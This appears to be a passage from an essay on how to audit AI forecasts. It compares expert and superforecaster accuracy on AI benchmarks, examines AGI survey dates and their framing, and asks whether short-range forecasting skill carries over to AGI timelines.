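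Amodei's six-month deadline passed on 10 September 2025. If "the code" meant software in general, he was wrong. Google, one of the companies best placed to use AI, told investors that October that AI was generating nearly half of its code. Amodei said the same month that his prediction had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, but he hadn't limited it to those companies in March. Whether he was right also depends on which code is counted. AI's share of everything that programmers and models type, including throwaway scripts, could be much higher than its share of the code in finished products. For the twelve-month mark, he said only that AI "may" be writing essentially all the code, so no count in March 2026 could have refuted that claim.

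Both men expected AI to change a whole occupation sooner than it did. But two examples don't establish a pattern, especially when people remember them because they were wrong. A fair audit would collect every dated claim that prominent AI researchers made in a given year, including the dull ones, and check what happened.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament comes closer to this because the organisers chose the questions and recorded everyone's probabilities before the results were known. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 outcomes, four of which concerned what AI systems could do. Three were performance on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions testing understanding of long passages). The fourth was gold-medal performance at the International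 Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts | Evidence for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 to 1 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 to 1 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 to 1 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 to 1 |

The last column divides the experts' probability by the superforecasters', as in the earlier comparison of A and B. The same improvements in language models lay behind all four results, so it is safer to treat them as closer to one surprise than four, which would favour the experts by perhaps 3 to 1. If the results were unrelated, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

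A forecast can be reasonable even if it gave the actual result a low probability, because someone who has little idea what a model will score has to spread her probability over many possible scores. But these errors were all in the same direction. The models did much better than either group had expected, and even the experts gave Olympiad gold less than a one-in-eleven chance.

Forecasters in the same tournament overestimated progress in some climate technologies. Superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would take 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air in 2024, and climate experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Adjusting every forecast to assume faster progress would have improved the AI benchmark forecasts but made the climate forecasts even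 worse.

Combining forecasts helped more than choosing between groups. Across all the subjects, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat a rule that always predicted no change, but it didn't beat a rule that continued the current trend. For nearer-term questions, a fact-checker may therefore do better comparing a famous person's forecast with a trend line than with another famous person's.

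The experts gave more probability to fast AI progress and were also more worried about its consequences. Hadshar gives their median estimate of the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 as 3 per cent, against 0.38 per cent for superforecasters. Among individuals, as an earlier section explained, accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risks, so the experts' better short-range AI forecasts may not mean that their long-range ones are better too. That comparison used accuracy on all the resolved questions, including those about hydrogen and nuclear weapons, so it could have missed a link between accuracy on AI benchmarks and particular views of AI. Such a link would be hard to establish with so few AI questions.

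Hadshar reports that the participating teams argued about the record, citing the poor history of forecasts about advanced AI as a reason to expect it late and faster-than-predicted recent progress as a reason to expect it early. Both statements were true, but the first was about forecasts of human-level AI, mostly from decades ago, and the second was about what particular systems could do.

### A panel that forecasts every month

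The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects predictions from AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters. It repeats some questions, so outsiders can see how the panel's views change. They can also check its nearer-term forecasts once the predicted dates have passed.

In the first results from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting. The forecasts were also highly uncertain. About half of that uncertainty came from disagreement among experts, and the other half from individual experts being unsure. So even someone who knew which expert to trust would face a wide range of outcomes.

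One forecast may soon be settled. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes this as AI "solving" a problem, which leaves out that substantial help, an easier condition to meet, would also count. OpenAI and an Anthropic researcher have already announced solutions produced with AI to two of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. If mathematicians accept either proof, the event will have happened within about a year of the forecast's publication.

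A solution in 2026 would count as a success for a forecast that gave a 60 per cent chance of one by 2040. But spreading that chance evenly over 15 years implies a chance of only about 6 per cent in each year that begins without a solution. An expert who had thought of it that way should be surprised by a solution in 2026. She would have less reason for surprise if she had put most of her probability in the first few years.

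In spring 2026 the panel also gave dates for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

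Journalists could easily report 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not, but it isn't. If the chance of AGI before 2100 is 80 per cent, and half of that falls before 2050, the chance by 2050 is only about 40 per cent. (Medians from a whole panel don't multiply exactly, so this is a rough figure.)

Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to expect the panel's short-range forecasts to prove too slow, as the tournament's did. It is a much weaker reason to move the panel's AGI date earlier, because the panel's definition of AGI covers every non-physical occupation, and benchmarks provide little evidence about many of them.

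Even a well-designed panel's forecasts need careful reporting. In February 2026 the institute published forecasts of when AI would outperform superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's blog post made superforecasters sound "bullish", while the full report was more guarded. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the question, but readers can check this complaint by comparing the two documents.

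### What surveys of AI researchers can verify

The most widely cited dates for AGI come from three surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, run by the research group AI Impacts. It asked some of them when they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when they expected the "full automation of labor", meaning machines that can do the same for every occupation.

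| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation of labour by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In the 2023 survey, the dates for HLMI and full automation were 69 years apart. Full automation shouldn't come later than HLMI, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. The report also mistakenly attributes to this survey a looser definition of HLMI from an earlier survey by other researchers, which required only that machines could do most professions as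 well as a typical human. Under the 2023 survey's actual wording, the gap can't be the time between inventing machines and using them. It shows that at least one set of answers depended heavily on how the survey framed the question.

The HLMI date barely moved in the six years to 2022, then came 13 years closer, to 2047, in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, which gave researchers a good reason to change their minds. But if one year's news could move the date by 13 years, the next year's might do so again, so 2047 is far less settled than a precise year suggests.

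AI Impacts calculates a survey date of this kind by fitting a curve to each person's answers, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent. The date isn't a prediction that the event will happen in that year, so neither the arrival of HLMI in 2035 nor its absence in 2060 would refute the 2023 survey. Respondents to the same survey gave, on average, a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2027, so if it hasn't arrived by the end of that year, that will be the outcome they thought most likely. When a journalist cites the survey, a checker can verify that these researchers gave these answers to this wording in 2023 and that the journalist has reported them correctly, but can't use the survey to verify that AGI will arrive in 2047.

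Some of the surveys' smaller forecasts can be checked against events. In 2016 researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2024 AI would translate languages as well as a fluent amateur, and that by 2026 it would write high-school essays that earned good marks. AI did both earlier than forecast, and could write the essays by about 2023. According to the 80,000 Hours review that Lenz cited, researchers in the 2022 survey didn't expect AI to write simple Python programs until about 2027, but it could do so by 2023 or 2024. Physical tasks took longer than expected. The 2016 respondents expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but robots still couldn't do so by then.

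A check of the researchers' forecasts should use only the milestones whose predicted dates have passed. A milestone predicted for 2050 can arrive early but can't be late yet, so an audit that counts early arrivals and leaves out everything still pending will always find that researchers are too pessimistic. For example, the researchers expected a machine to match the best students in the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, around 2050. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's paper, on which the best student had scored 90. That looks like an error of 25 years, but the forecast should be left out of the check because its date hasn't passed. Among the milestones whose dates have passed, the researchers' predictions were too late for language and too early for laundry.

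### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

Almost all this evidence covers either a few years or predictions too vague to score. One exception is a study by Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters. In 1988 and 1997 he asked experts on world politics for probabilities that certain changes would happen within 5, 10 and 25 years. He and three colleagues published the results in 2023, after the longest forecasts had come due.

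The questions were about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which national borders would change. Specialists in nuclear proliferation predicted it more accurately than generalists did, even over 25 years. Specialists had no such advantage on border changes, where accuracy declined faster as the forecasts reached further ahead. Forecasters can therefore have some skill over 25 years, and in this study that skill lasted better on the topic where expertise already helped over shorter periods.

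The result depended on a handful of events. When Tetlock and his colleagues recalculated it for alternative histories, the specialists' advantage grew if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022 and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. They had also chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Specialists could study countries that had already acquired nuclear weapons, but people who predict AGI have no earlier cases to study.

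The study still suggests that if experts beat generalists on short-range questions about a topic, their advantage may last on longer-range ones. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts did beat superforecasters on short-range questions about AI. They gave the four results an average probability of 24.6 per cent, while superforecasters gave them 9.7 per cent. This is only a modest reason to give AI experts more weight on AGI, because the evidence covers just two political topics and four related AI questions.

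### Does accuracy carry over to AGI?

The argument against using any of this record is that AGI is a different kind of question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that no AGI forecast has resolved, and that someone could be well calibrated on whether a model will pass 90 per cent on MMLU by a certain year but badly calibrated on when machines will match human intelligence. AI researchers know the technology but haven't trained as forecasters, while superforecasters have the training but lack the technical knowledge. The report finds no empirical basis for deciding whether technical knowledge or forecasting training matters more.

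Good's 1978 date for AGI was wrong, so it is slightly too strong to say that no AGI forecast has resolved. But no forecast of when AGI will arrive could have been proved right yet. The tournament also provides a little evidence about which kind of expertise matters for forecasting AI, though only over a few years and on a few tests. The main problem remains that a forecaster can be right about every benchmark and still misjudge how far success on benchmarks is from AGI.

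Forecasts can also influence what they predict. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Chip makers adopted it as a target, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". If investors pay for larger AI systems because they expect a trend to continue, it may continue partly because of their spending. A forecaster who extrapolates the trend will then build up a good record, which could end abruptly when the funding runs out.

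Doubt about whether accuracy carries over puts a limit on how much any record can achieve. Suppose that A, who gives AGI an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2036, has beaten B, who gives it 20, on so many short-range AI questions that luck is out of the question. A reader thinks there is one chance in three that this skill carries over to AGI, and that if it doesn't, A and B are equally likely to have the better forecast. The chance that A has the better forecast is then

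> 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

so the reader's own estimate for AGI rises from 50 per cent, halfway between the two, to 60. Another thousand benchmark questions would leave it at 60. It would rise further only with evidence that the skill carries over, such as a finding that people who predicted AI benchmarks well in 2022 also did better on the tournament's broader questions about AI and the economy, which come due in 2030.
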